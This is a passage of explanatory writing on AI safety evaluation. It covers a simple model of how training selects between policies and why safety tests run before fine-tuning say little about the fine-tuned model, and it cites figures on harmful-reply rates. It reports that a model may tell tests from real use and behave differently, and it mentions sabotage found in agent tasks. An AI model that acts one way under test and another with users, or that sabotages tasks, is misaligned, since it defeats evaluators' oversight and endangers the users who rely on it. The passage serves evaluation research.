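A simple model explains the change. Let wᵢ be the chance that the model follows policy i, rᵢ the average reward for that policy in training, and R the average over all policies. If each chance depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ, then training changes the score at the rate

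> dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R).

Suppose both policies start at 50%, and on questions labelled A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls equally fast. Training keeps selecting Alice, whatever Alice does on questions labelled B, and leaves the behaviour of both policies unchanged.

In a version with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it performing poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. The researchers deliberately built these conditions into the models and present the results as proof that such failures are possible. The results are not evidence of how often the failures arise naturally. This matters for safety because a model may be able to tell tests from real use. If its behaviour depended on that difference,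 training on test-like requests could improve its test results without changing its behaviour with real users.

### Safety tests run before specialization

Safety tests run on an assistant before fine-tuning are much weaker evidence about the fine-tuned model than about the original. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave maximally harmful replies to none of Qi and colleagues' 330 requests before it was trained on image conversations, and to 18.8% of them afterwards. Developers can't apply a standard correction to the earlier result, because the effect of training varies between models. Training on GSM8K increased harmful replies by 8.7 points in Qwen3-4B but left Qwen3-30B-A3B almost unchanged.

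The earlier tests are still worth running because they provide a baseline for measuring any loss. Also, a model that refused reliably before specialization probably has the knowledge that methods such as ThinkSafe need to restore its refusals.

Repeating the tests only at the end of training may not show which stage caused a problem. Latif and colleagues followed one version of OLMo 3 through its training and found 35.4% unsafe answers after pretraining, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The repeated tests should also use the same settings as customers will, including written reasoning if it will be on. Testers should count missing answers separately, because a reply that breaks off is not a refusal. In one safety test, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests.

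Refusal tests would not cover the sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues found, so a model that will act as an agent also needs tests on agent tasks. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a general assistant into a tutor for schoolchildren. The original developer's safety results don't show that the tutor is safe, so the company has to test the tutor.
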